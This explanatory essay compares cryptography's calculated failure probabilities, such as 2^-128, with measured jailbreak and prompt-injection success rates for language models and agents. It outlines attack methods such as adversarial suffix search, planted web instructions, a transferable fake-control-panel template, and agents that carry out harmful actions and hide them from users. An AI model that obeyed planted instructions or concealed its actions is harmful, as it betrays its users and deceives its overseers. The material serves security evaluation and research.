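# Negligible failure probabilities in cryptography and measured failure rates of trained models

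## What do a probability of 2^-128 and a 2% attack success rate each measure?

Cryptographers express the security of a code, signature or protocol as the probability that an attacker with stated resources can defeat it, and they commonly choose designs for which that probability is around 2^-128. People who test trained AI models report the fraction of test inputs, or of attempted attacks, that made the model misbehave. In 2026, 2% was a very good result on a test in which attackers plant instructions in the material a model reads.

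The comparison between the fields goes back to David Evans's 2018 keynote at a workshop on deep learning and security, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* Evans showed a table with one row each for cryptography, system security and adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on trained models. The table compared the attack success probability each field tolerates, how it describes the attacker, and whether it expects proofs. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (2019), Nicholas Carlini took up the success probabilities, crediting Evans, and added the level at which each field would call a system broken.

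| Field | Attack success probability | Counts as broken at |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 (about 3 × 10^-39) | 2^-127 (about 6 × 10^-39) |
| Systems security | 2^-32 (about 1 in 4 billion) | 2^-20 (about 1 in a million) |
| Machine learning | 2^-1 (1 in 2) | 2^0 (every time) |

These are round numbers for a lecture audience, and the bottom row is partly a joke. In that row, a defence that stopped half of all attacks counts as respectable, and only one that stopped none counts as failed. The numbers are also dated. The attacks of those years were mostly adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err, such as a photograph with a few pixels altered so that a classifier labels a dog as a truck. Attention has since moved to language models, and measured attack success rates have fallen far below one half on some tests.

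A probability of 2^-128 is the chance that a fair coin lands heads 128 times in a row. If an attacker had made a billion independent attempts every second since the Big Bang, each with that chance of working, the probability of even one success by now would be roughly one in a trillion. A 2% success rate lies between 2^-5 and 2^-6, so it would have to be halved about 122 times to reach 2^-128.

Cryptographers care about the difference between 2^-128 and 2^-127, as Carlini explained in a 2025 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*. Finding a 128-bit key should take about 2^128 steps. Someone who could do it in 2^127 would still be far from finishing in any realistic time, but cryptographers would call the cipher broken and start looking for a replacement, because attacks only improve. Similarly, *Security levels in cryptography*, by the mathematician Steven Galbraith, notes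 that a number theory program that solves its problem once in 2^10 runs is useless, and its buyer will switch to another package, but an attack that succeeds that often breaks a cryptographic scheme. That rate is about 0.1%, a twentieth of the 2% that counts as a good result for a language model.

### What testers of models count

A model's failure rate is the share of inputs on which it does what it should not. The input distribution is the source of those inputs, such as a month of customers' questions or a fixed set of photographs with random noise added. The same model will usually have a different failure rate on a different distribution, so a failure rate means little unless it comes with a stated distribution.

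An attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed on a given test, or the share of attackers who succeed when each gets k attempts. Most attack tests of language models use jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get an answer that the model's developer trained it to refuse. One method that Carlini helped develop adds a string of near-gibberish to the end of the request. A computer search adjusts the string until the model begins its reply with words of agreement, after which it usually goes on to answer. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user.

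The 2% comes from a prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a separate set of 129 scenarios, in which the model operated a web browser, no attack succeeded. Both rates are correct because each applies to a different test.

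The spread can be far wider than that. VentureBeat reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the setting, the safeguards and the number of attempts.

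What the attacker knows also matters. Evans distinguishes an oblivious attack, by someone who knows the model thoroughly but is unaware of the detector guarding it, from an adaptive attack, by someone who knows both. An adaptive attacker has the advantage of going second and can change the attack in response to the defence. Carlini said in the interview that an attacker only needs to study the defence already in place, for six months if necessary, and doesn't need an attack that defeats every possible defence.

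### What cryptographers bound

A cryptographic design normally has a security parameter n, a number that the designer can raise to make attacks harder and errors rarer. The usual example is the key length in bits. A probability f(n) is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n, meaning that for every constant c, f(n) is smaller than 1/n^c once n is large enough.

The function 2^-n has this property. For example, it is larger than 1/n^10 at n = 32 (2^-32 against 2^-50), but smaller for every n from 59 onwards. People also use "negligible" more loosely, for any probability too small to matter, and 2^-128 is the standard example.

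A security parameter is appealing because it is easy to raise. Adding one bit to a key doubles the work of guessing it and adds almost no work for the legitimate user. Developers of trained models have no comparable parameter. More training or an extra filter may well lower the measured attack success rate, but the design does not determine by how much.

A probability of 2^-128 is the chance that a single guess hits a random 128-bit key. An attacker's chance of success grows with the number of keys they try. Carlini roughly estimates that a determined individual can perform 2^60 steps on one machine and a nation perhaps 2^80. An attacker who tries 2^80 different keys succeeds with probability 2^-48, about one in 280 trillion.

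Guessing keys is only one way to attack a cipher, and cryptographers want a bound that holds for every attack. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013) discusses how to state such a bound with definite constants, so that it could in principle turn out false. Its example is a conjecture about AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. The conjecture implies that an attacker who sees 2^50 outputs of the cipher and performs 2^100 bit operations has at most a 2^-21 probability of breaking it. Breaking the cipher here means distinguishing it from a randomly chosen permutation, a much easier goal than recovering the key.

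One in two million is far less startling than 2^-128, but it applies to an enormous budget and covers every method of attack within that budget, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

### Why the numbers differ in kind

Cryptographers derive a probability of 2^-128 from a system's design and an assumption, such as that factoring large integers is hard, so the number is justified only if the assumption is true. They can't measure it, because such events are too rare to count and no set of observations can cover all attackers. For AES, the assumption is that no attack is much faster than trying every key. Carlini points out that AES has no general proof of security, only arguments that rule out particular known attacks and more than two decades in which the best cryptanalysts have failed to break it.

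A measured rate needs no such assumption. It records how often failures occurred on the test inputs, and for those inputs it is very reliable. Applying it to other inputs is harder. The average rate is often a fair guide to accidental failures, because future ordinary inputs tend to resemble past ones. It is a weaker guide to attacks, because attackers don't choose inputs at random and have good reason to try ones the testers did not.

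Carlini's account of how image classifiers fail explains why that search works. A classifier divides the space of possible images, which has thousands of dimensions, into regions, one for each label. If a correctly labelled image is changed in a random direction, the change usually has to be large before the label changes. But there is nearly always some direction in which a very small change is enough, and an attacker with access to the model can calculate it. A test with random noise would therefore find hardly any failures, while an attacker would find one almost every time, and both results would be correct for the inputs they cover.

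Carlini's 2021 talk, *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, described a re-test of 13 defences published at leading machine learning conferences between 2018 and 2020. Carlini and three co-authors attacked each defence with methods adapted to it, and accuracy under attack fell to roughly zero for all 13. Most of the attack methods already existed. The original evaluations had used weaker attacks, and their results held only for those attacks.

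A successful attack is harder to define for a model than for a cipher. Cryptographers begin with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources, and then define exactly what counts as winning. Evans (2019), in *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, asked whether machine learning could ever have threat models that precise. He used Carlini's term "pre-Shannon" for the state of the field at the time, a reference to Claude Shannon, who developed the mathematical theory of secrecy in the 1940s.

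One reason to expect the difficulty to last is that people train models for tasks they cannot specify exactly. In the December 2018 talk *Can Machine Learning Ever Be Trustworthy?*, Evans observed that nobody would need machine learning if they had a precise specification. Without one, somebody has to judge whether an output was a failure, and the judge makes mistakes too. The talk also repeated the comparison of the three fields and noted that there were "huge gaps to close", by which Evans meant unrealistic threat models, verification methods that worked only on tiny models, and experimental defences that were often broken quickly.

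### Attempts and nines

For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, the number of attempts an attacker can make may matter more than the points above. Carlini said in the interview that the best defended image classifiers keep an accuracy of 50 to 70% under attack. Researchers can fairly call that a remarkable advance on zero, but at 70% accuracy an attacker only has to try about four times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 76% for p = 0.3 and k = 4.

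Real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula can overstate how much repeated attempts help an attacker. At 17.8% per attempt, it predicts almost certain success by the 200th attempt on Claude Opus 4.6, but the measured rate was 78.6%. Presumably some scenarios in that test were easy to attack, while in others almost every attack failed. Repeated attempts still more than quadrupled the success rate.

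Carlini added that in machine learning "you never get 5 nines of reliability". Five nines means 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000. This is a generalisation from experience, and no theorem rules out a trained model doing better. One in 100,000 is about 2^-17, so a model that reached five nines against attackers would still count as broken by the standard in Carlini's table for ordinary systems security, which is less strict than the one for cryptography.

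A model with a failure rate of 2%, or even 30%, may still be fit for use. Carlini noted that a cipher only has to resist attack, while a model has to be useful first and robust second. Carlini's median prediction was that models would stay roughly as vulnerable as they were and that engineers would design systems to account for this, much as companies already assume that any employee can make a mistake. For example, a program outside the model could block it from typing anything into a password field.

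Whether such arrangements are enough depends on the stakes, which can be high in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Among other things, people in the field want a model not to obey instructions planted by a stranger, help someone build a weapon capable of mass killing, or deceive the people who oversee it. Can any property of this sort hold with a failure probability as low as those cryptographers work with, and should it have to?

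## Where does the cryptographer's number come from, and what does it leave out?

Once cryptographers assume that a mathematical problem is hard, calculating a figure such as 2^-128 is mostly simple arithmetic. Surprises tend to come from the assumption. A large one came in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

### Negligible functions

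Formally, a function of the security parameter n is "negligible" if, for every constant c, it is smaller than 1/n^c once n is large enough. Because the definition applies to functions, no single number can meet it.

For example, 2^-√n is negligible, because it is smaller than 1/n^c whenever √n is larger than c × log2(n), and a square root eventually outgrows any multiple of a logarithm. The function n^-100 is not negligible, because it equals 1/n^c when c = 100, and it would have to be smaller.

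The definition can seem backwards at the sizes people use. At n = 128, the non-negligible function n^-100 equals 2^-700, while the negligible function 2^-√n is about 1 in 2,500. The negligible function becomes smaller only when n reaches about 5 million.

Theorists use negligible functions because they are easy to combine. If each attempt at an attack succeeds with negligible probability, then an attacker who makes n^3 attempts, or any other polynomial number, still succeeds with negligible probability. Theorists can therefore combine many components in a proof without keeping track of constants. However, an engineer can't determine from the result how long a key should be.

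An October 2026 result shows how large the gap between theory and practice can be. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. For about 25 years, complexity theorists had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that solving 3-SAT takes time that grows like 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. One of Anthropic's internal models found the core of the algorithm without human input.

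OpenAI refuted this widely used hypothesis at about the same time. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the details of OpenAI's version that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm is no faster than exhaustive search on any problem a real attacker might face.

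### Concrete security

People who have to choose a key length use concrete security instead. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker who performs at most t steps succeeds with probability greater than ε. For an attacker who guesses 128-bit keys, ε = t/2^128, so 2^80 guesses succeed with probability 2^-48. More generally, cryptographers say a system has 128 bits of security if t/ε is at least about 2^128 for every attack. An attacker can perform fewer steps, but the chance of success falls in proportion.

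The size of a step matters too. Bernstein and Chou report in *CryptAttackTester* that a brute-force search for an AES-128 key takes a median of less than 2^141.89 bit operations. The median search tries half of the keys, or 2^127, so each guess takes about 30,000 bit operations.

The security level can also be much lower than the key length. P-256, a widely used standard for elliptic-curve cryptography, has 256-bit keys. The best published general attack takes about 2^128 steps, the square root of the number of possible keys, so engineers rate P-256 at 128 bits.

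### Why 128 bits?

An attacker who has copied an encrypted file can test keys on their own machines, and the file's owner won't notice and can't stop them. This is called an offline attack, and only money and time limit the number of guesses.

The attacker may also be able to wait for better methods. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in a release of 2 December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). A designer therefore has to allow for the computers and mathematics of the next few decades as well as today's.

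Bitcoin mining is an example of a very large computing budget. In 2025 the world's miners together computed roughly 10^21 hashes per second. At that rate they would compute 2^80 hashes in about 20 minutes, so Carlini's rough estimate of 2^80 steps for a nation may be too low. Machines that tested keys equally fast could try every 80-bit key in that time. If they tested AES keys for a year, they would try about 2^95 of them and have a chance of about one in 10 billion of finding a particular 128-bit key.

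Some of the remaining margin is needed against attackers who don't care whose key they find. If 2^40 users have encrypted the same known text under different 128-bit keys, an attacker can check each guess against all of them at once. After 2^80 guesses, the chance of finding at least one key is about 2^-8, or 1 in 256.

Designers accept much weaker security levels when each guess requires a live interaction, because the defender can limit the number of attempts. The 2017 edition of the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards body, allowed at most 100 consecutive failed password attempts on an account. An attacker who uses all 100 on a random six-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting in. For biometric systems such as fingerprint readers, the same edition required a false match rate of at most 1 in 1,000. That is about 2^-10, which would be far too high a chance of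 guessing an encryption key.

In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a joint result, such as the winner of an auction, without showing each other their data. Designers of these protocols often accept a probability of 2^-40, about one in a trillion, that a cheater escapes detection. They call this a 40-bit statistical security parameter. "Statistical" means that extra computing power doesn't help the cheater, who needs the honest party's random choices to come out a certain way during a live run. A cheater making one attempt per second would take about 35,000 years to make 2^40 attempts.

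If a developer has published a language model's weights, an attacker can search for a working jailbreak offline. If the model is available only through a company's servers, the company can watch the attempts and close the attacker's account, although the attacker may be able to practice on a similar public model first.

### An error rate that designers can calculate

The figures so far describe attackers, but some cryptographic systems also have a probability of failing when everybody follows the rules. One is ML-KEM, which NIST standardised in 2024 as FIPS 203. Two computers use it to agree on a secret key over a public connection, and its designers intended it to resist quantum computers. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already support it, according to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

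The two computers can, very rarely, end up with different keys. The standard calls this a decapsulation failure and gives its probability for each version of the scheme.

| Version | Probability of decapsulation failure | In decimal |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 2^-138.8 | about 2 × 10^-42 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 2^-164.8 | about 2 × 10^-50 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 2^-174.8 | about 2 × 10^-53 |

The designers calculated these rates rather than measuring them. They could do this because the failures come from random noise that the scheme adds on purpose. The receiver publishes a set of linear equations in some secret numbers, with a small random error in each equation. The errors turn the otherwise easy task of solving for the secrets into the Module-LWE (module learning with errors) problem, on which ML-KEM's security depends. The sender adds more noise when encrypting.

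All the arithmetic is modulo 3,329, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The sender encodes each of 256 message bits as either 0 or 1,665, which is about halfway round. The receiver uses the secret numbers to remove everything except each bit's value and some noise, then rounds to the nearer of the two values. This gives the wrong bit only if the noise exceeds about 832, a quarter of the way round.

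In ML-KEM-768, the software generates each small error from four coin flips. It subtracts the number of heads in one pair from the number in the other, which gives a whole number from −2 to 2. The leftover noise on a message bit is a sum of about 1,500 products of such numbers, plus some rounding error. This total is typically below 200. A computer can combine the known distributions of these errors to calculate the minute probability that the total exceeds 832. Multiplying that probability by 256, the number of bits in the message, bounds the probability that any bit is wrong.

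The probability is over random coins that the designers specified, so they know the input distribution exactly. The developer of a language model doesn't write the users' questions and has no formula for how often each will come up.

An attacker might still try to cause failures by choosing unusually large noise, since each failure reveals a little about the receiver's secret. ML-KEM therefore requires the sender to derive the noise from the message with a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. The receiver repeats the derivation and rejects anything that doesn't match. An attacker can still hash huge numbers of messages offline and send only those that produce noise likely to cause a failure. This attack is the main reason for making the failure rate so much lower than honest users would need.

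### Assumptions that nobody has proved

The evidence for ML-KEM's security is weaker than the evidence for its error rate, because nobody has proved that Module-LWE, or any other problem behind public-key encryption, is hard. Such a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, which is still an open question in theoretical computer science.

SIKE, another method for agreeing on a key, shows how badly an assumption can fail. In July 2022 NIST selected it as one of four candidates for further study in its competition for post-quantum standards. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a secret key for the smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. SIKE's designers had intended that version to be as hard to break as AES-128. The attack broke the largest version in less than a day, so raising the security parameter added only hours to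 the attack.

The attack used a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 and some extra information that each party in SIKE sends to the other. The method underlying SIKE dates from 2011, so the theorem was available from the start, but it took 11 years for someone to see that it applied.

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed weaknesses in systems already in use (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed". They saw no immediate threat to the public, and NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected.

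If the weaknesses have always existed, any security level calculated without accounting for them was too high from the day it was published, and no one could have discovered the error from years of trouble-free use.

Outside experts have tried to work out which systems are affected. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, reached a similar view of P-256 but noted that no public paper shows how weak it might be. Both conclusions are informed guesses. If they are right, the error concerns one of the most heavily studied areas of cryptography, which dates from 1985.

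In the same week, on 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that raised concern about ML-KEM's own assumption. The algorithm solves some problems about module lattices, the structures behind ML-KEM. For a fixed number of components, its running time grows like n^(O(log n)), where n is the size of each component. Cryptographers had expected the running time of any attack to grow far faster. However, ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and gains strength by adding components.

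A group of cryptographers reviewed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and concluded that it needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks on the standards. Using it against even the smallest version would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. They expect the attack to improve, but consider it an open question whether improvements will ever reduce the computation needed to break the standards. For now, the result has weakened a belief about how security grows at enormous sizes but has not changed the concrete security of ML-KEM.

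### Errors in the analysis of attacks

A security level also depends on an estimate of the resources the best known attack would need, and these estimates are often wrong. Bernstein and Chou give five examples of serious errors, four of them in peer-reviewed papers. One paper from 2019 claimed that a quantum attack on a lattice problem would not overtake an older method until a measure of problem size reached about 6,000. Correcting a sign error lowered that threshold to 2,000.

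Errors also make attacks look better than they are. In 2010, Nick Howgrave-Graham and Antoine Joux published an algorithm for certain knapsack problems with an estimated running time of about 2^(0.3113n). A year later, other researchers reported a mistake and corrected the exponent to 0.337n. At n = 400, the correction makes the estimated running time more than 1,000 times longer.

Checking proofs by computer would not remove most of these errors, because analyses of attacks are rarely proofs. Cryptographers rely on heuristic arguments and on experiments with small versions of the problem, because the fastest attack proven to work is usually much slower than the fastest one experts believe works. If they counted only proven attacks, they would overestimate the security of their systems.

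Bernstein and Chou wrote software to make these experiments stricter. A researcher has to define an attack completely and give formulas for how much computation it needs and how likely it is to succeed. The software simulates the attack at small sizes and compares the results with the formulas. They tested it on the main family of attacks against McEliece, an encryption system from 1978. Earlier analyses had left out overheads that add up to roughly 10 bits, a factor of about 1,000. In this case the omissions made the system look weaker than it is.

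The cryptographer's number rests partly on measurement. People measure how the computation needed for an attack grows on small problems, then extrapolate to far larger ones. The extrapolation applies only to attacks that somebody has thought of.

The same work estimates that breaking AES-128 takes 2^141.89 bit operations, less than half the 2^143 gates that NIST estimated for its post-quantum competition. NIST used the difficulty of breaking AES-128 as the minimum security level for candidates, and made some decisions on very close comparisons with its estimate. In Carlini's table, a sound cipher and a broken one also differ by only a factor of two. Evidently cryptographers don't know how much computation an attack takes as precisely as that convention suggests.

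AI-generated attacks make checking more urgent. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic researchers had used a model to weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a shortened form of AES. Neither finding affected a system in production. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack is easy to verify, because anybody can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key. It is much harder to verify a modest speed-up of an attack that is still far too slow to run. A machine-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

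### Bugs and side channels

Such calculations describe an abstract algorithm, but attackers face a particular piece of software on a particular machine, and the software is usually easier to attack than the mathematics.

A famous bug removed most of the randomness that all these probabilities depend on. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, deleted some lines from the OpenSSL encryption library because they triggered warnings from a testing tool. This left the random number generator with almost no input except the number that the operating system had assigned to the running program. For a given type of machine and key, it could produce only 32,768 different keys, so an attacker who picked one of them at random had a 2^-15 chance of guessing correctly, whatever the key's nominal length. The bug did not become public until 2008.

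A side channel is physical information that leaks from a computation, such as how long it takes or how much power it uses. Some software for Kyber, the design on which NIST based ML-KEM, leaked timing information when it divided a number that depended on the secret key. On certain processors, the time a division takes varies with the number being divided. Researchers used these timing differences to recover secret keys, in some cases within minutes, in an attack known as KyberSlash, even though the calculated failure rate of 2^-138.8 or lower was still correct.

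Cryptographers can include some side channels in their models, and careful programmers avoid operations whose timing depends on a secret. But each model covers only the leaks its author thought of.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to account for such problems in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were writing about low-probability catastrophes, such as the possibility that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. When an expert calculates a tiny probability, they argued, the risk that the calculation rests on a mistake may be far larger than the calculated probability. In the terms used here, the total is

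P(fail) = P(fail | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(fail | argument unsound) × P(unsound).

Suppose a system fails with probability 2^-128 if its security argument is sound, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of the argument's assumptions is false. If the system is certain to fail in that case, the total probability of failure is 2^-128 × 0.999 + 1 × 0.001, or almost exactly 1 in 1,000. Doubling the key length to 256 bits would not noticeably change this total, because nearly all of it comes from the chance of a false assumption.

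The probability of failure when the argument is unsound can be less than 1. For SIKE, it was close to 1 against anyone with an ordinary computer and the right idea. For a cipher whose designers had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the refutation would have changed almost nothing in practice. If a false assumption led to a usable attack only one time in 100, the total in the example would be 1 in 100,000, or about 2^-17, which is still far larger than 2^-128.

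The 1 in 1,000 figure is a degree of belief, and people will disagree about it. It looks far too optimistic for new assumptions. Of the 15 candidates in the third round of NIST's post-quantum competition, at least two, SIKE and Rainbow, were broken in 2022. Ward Beullens broke the smallest version of Rainbow, a signature scheme, in a weekend on a laptop. For AES, 1 in 1,000 may well be too pessimistic.

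Cryptographers can reply that they usually claim only that a system is about as hard to break as guessing its key, provided that a stated assumption is true, and not that its total probability of failure is 2^-128. A large enough key makes guessing impractical, so the remaining doubt about the design is mostly about the assumption, which anyone can read and try to refute. Thousands of systems rely on the same few assumptions, so each assumption has received decades of attention from people who would become famous for refuting it. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence in a system should come from its capacity to withstand scrutiny and adapt to discoveries, not from an absence of attacks.

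Each failed attempt to refute an assumption adds some evidence that it is true. Suppose that a serious attempt would succeed nine times out of ten if the assumption were false. After one failed attempt, a credence of 1 in 1,000 that it is false should fall to about 1 in 10,000. Valsorda found the recent lattice result mildly reassuring for this kind of reason, since it suggests that the AI companies have been attacking ML-KEM and that this was the best they could find. CIRG asked the companies to publish their failed attacks as well, including which systems resisted and how much effort went into each.

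But it would take about 35 more failed attempts, all independent, to get from 1 in 10,000 down to 2^-128. Real attempts are far from independent, because cryptanalysts read the same papers and tend to try the same ideas first. Decades of failure by human experts may also be a poor guide to what an AI model will find, and the December disclosure is some evidence of that. In *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) was more optimistic than Green about how ciphers would fare against AI, because cryptographers habitually over-engineer them. AES-128, for instance, scrambles data in ten rounds, and an attack on a shortened version can improve a lot before it threatens the full cipher. Spare rounds help against this kind of gradual progress, but they would not have helped SIKE.

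The CIRG group's advice fits the formula fairly well. They advised choosing the highest security level an application can support and encouraged hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each scheme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resting on a false assumption, and the chances are independent, the chance that both do is 1 in a million. They also recommended building systems in which engineers can replace a broken scheme quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI are having to replace schemes now, and have brought their own move to post-quantum cryptography forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

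## How low are the measured failure rates of trained models now?

In the second half of 2026, the lowest published failure rates for leading models ranged from about one in 10,000 to about one in 30, depending on the test. The same model can score best on one test and poorly on another.

### How testers produce a rate

The 2% rate for Claude Opus 5 mentioned earlier comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the capabilities and safety report published with the model, explains how the benchmark works.

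The benchmark has 28 scenarios. In each one, an agent (a model that can use tools such as a browser or an email account) works on a realistic task and reads text that an attacker has planted. The attack succeeds if the agent does something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money.

The testers took the attacks from a public competition, removed duplicates, and kept 1,130 that tended to work on more than one model. Most malicious web pages probably contain weaker attacks, so a rate of 0.2% on this benchmark doesn't mean that one such page in 500 gets through. On the other hand, the attackers were not targeting Opus 5 and could not adjust to its responses. Anthropic marks the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable, because that model was in the competition and some people designed their attacks for it.

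Testers also choose the number of attempts, k. A rate for k = 15 is the probability that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

Measured success rates also depend on how strictly a test defines a successful attack. In Anthropic's browser test, a program checks whether the harmful action took place. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes an earlier Gray Swan competition with a much stricter rule, under which an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user. If an agent sent someone's private data and then mentioned it in its reply, the attacker got no credit. The success rates from that competition are therefore lower than the rates at which agents did harm.

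Finally, tests differ in whether the attacker adapts. Anthropic's coding test uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves by trial and error. Shade trained on 40 scenarios against older models, then made 200 attempts against the new ones in each of the same scenarios. Anthropic describes these conditions as deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually can't practice on the exact system they want to attack, and every extra attempt makes detection more likely.

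### One model, several rates

In Dziemian's competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. On another Gray Swan benchmark, made up of especially strong attacks, they succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The competition rate includes all the failed attempts, and the competition used the strict rule about concealment.

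Different tests can also rank models differently. The table shows three of Anthropic's models, all using extended thinking and none with added safeguards.

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | Browser test, per attempt | Coding test, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% | 0.56% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% | 0.45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% | 0.31% |

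Sonnet 5 is the weakest of the three on the Gray Swan benchmark and the strongest on the other two tests. Mythos 5 is nearly level with Opus 5 on the benchmark, but attacks on it succeeded eight times as often in the browser. The benchmark results in the first column could easily mislead a company choosing a model to operate a browser. The 3.70% in the browser test is the rate for the model alone. No attack in that test succeeded against Opus 5 once Anthropic switched on its strongest safeguards, but that result is for the whole product.

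A model's score can differ between editions of the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts on the 1,130 attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 27.0% for Sol on a later set of 1,810 attacks, which includes some from an April competition. The new attacks may be better, but the two companies may also have tested Sol with different safeguards.

This makes it hard to compare the best models from the two companies. GPT-6 Astra scored 8.5% on the larger set, and Opus 5 scored 2.0% on the smaller one. If switching to the smaller set lowered Astra's score by the same proportion as Sol's, Astra would have scored about 6% on it. That suggests Opus 5 is more robust on this kind of test, but the estimate is rough, and the browser results show how wrong such extrapolations can be.

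### The latest rates for attacks

On single attempts at the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. One attempt against Sol was therefore more likely to succeed than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Muse Spark did best among models from companies other than Anthropic, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time.

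OpenAI has made fast progress since then, at least on its own tests. It uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to test its models against indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside material, and direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. The success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a success rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rate for GPT-6 Astra was 0.01%.

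One failure in 10,000 is about the lowest published rate for attacks on a leading model. However, OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra to resist prompt injection, so the test may measure resistance to a familiar style of attack better than to a new one. Astra's 8.5% failure rate on Gray Swan's benchmark is some evidence of this. If each attempt there had succeeded with probability 0.21%, an attacker with 15 attempts would have succeeded only about 3% of the time.

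The low rates also don't extend to every model in the series. Cross (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol matched Astra on direct attacks but failed on 2.87% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks are presumably harder to resist because an agent has to read outside material closely and use it, so it can't protect itself by ignoring everything in it.

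When large numbers of people attack a model, they still break it. In the competition that Dziemian described, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios over three weeks. They succeeded 8,648 times and broke every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes continued at a roughly constant rate until the end, so the participants had not run out of ideas.

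They also found that some attacks work across many scenarios and models. One template, which presents the task as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 of the models with little modification. When Gray Swan re-ran a sample of successful attacks on all 13 models, those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. Attacks on weaker models seldom worked on stronger ones.

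Failure rates have not changed much with newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the firm's safety tests, reports that in a competition the firm held in November 2026, the failure rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In the tracker's jailbreak results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, attackers succeeded on 1.4% of single attempts to get help with chemical weapons and 2.9% of those to get help with biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%.

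The tracker's competition figures include 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, and 2.8% of the attempts broke a model. Each attempt is a single message, so someone who succeeds with the tenth message of a conversation adds nine failed attempts to the count. Only 1,179 of the participants broke a model. A skilled attacker's chance of success in one conversation may therefore be far higher than 2.8%.

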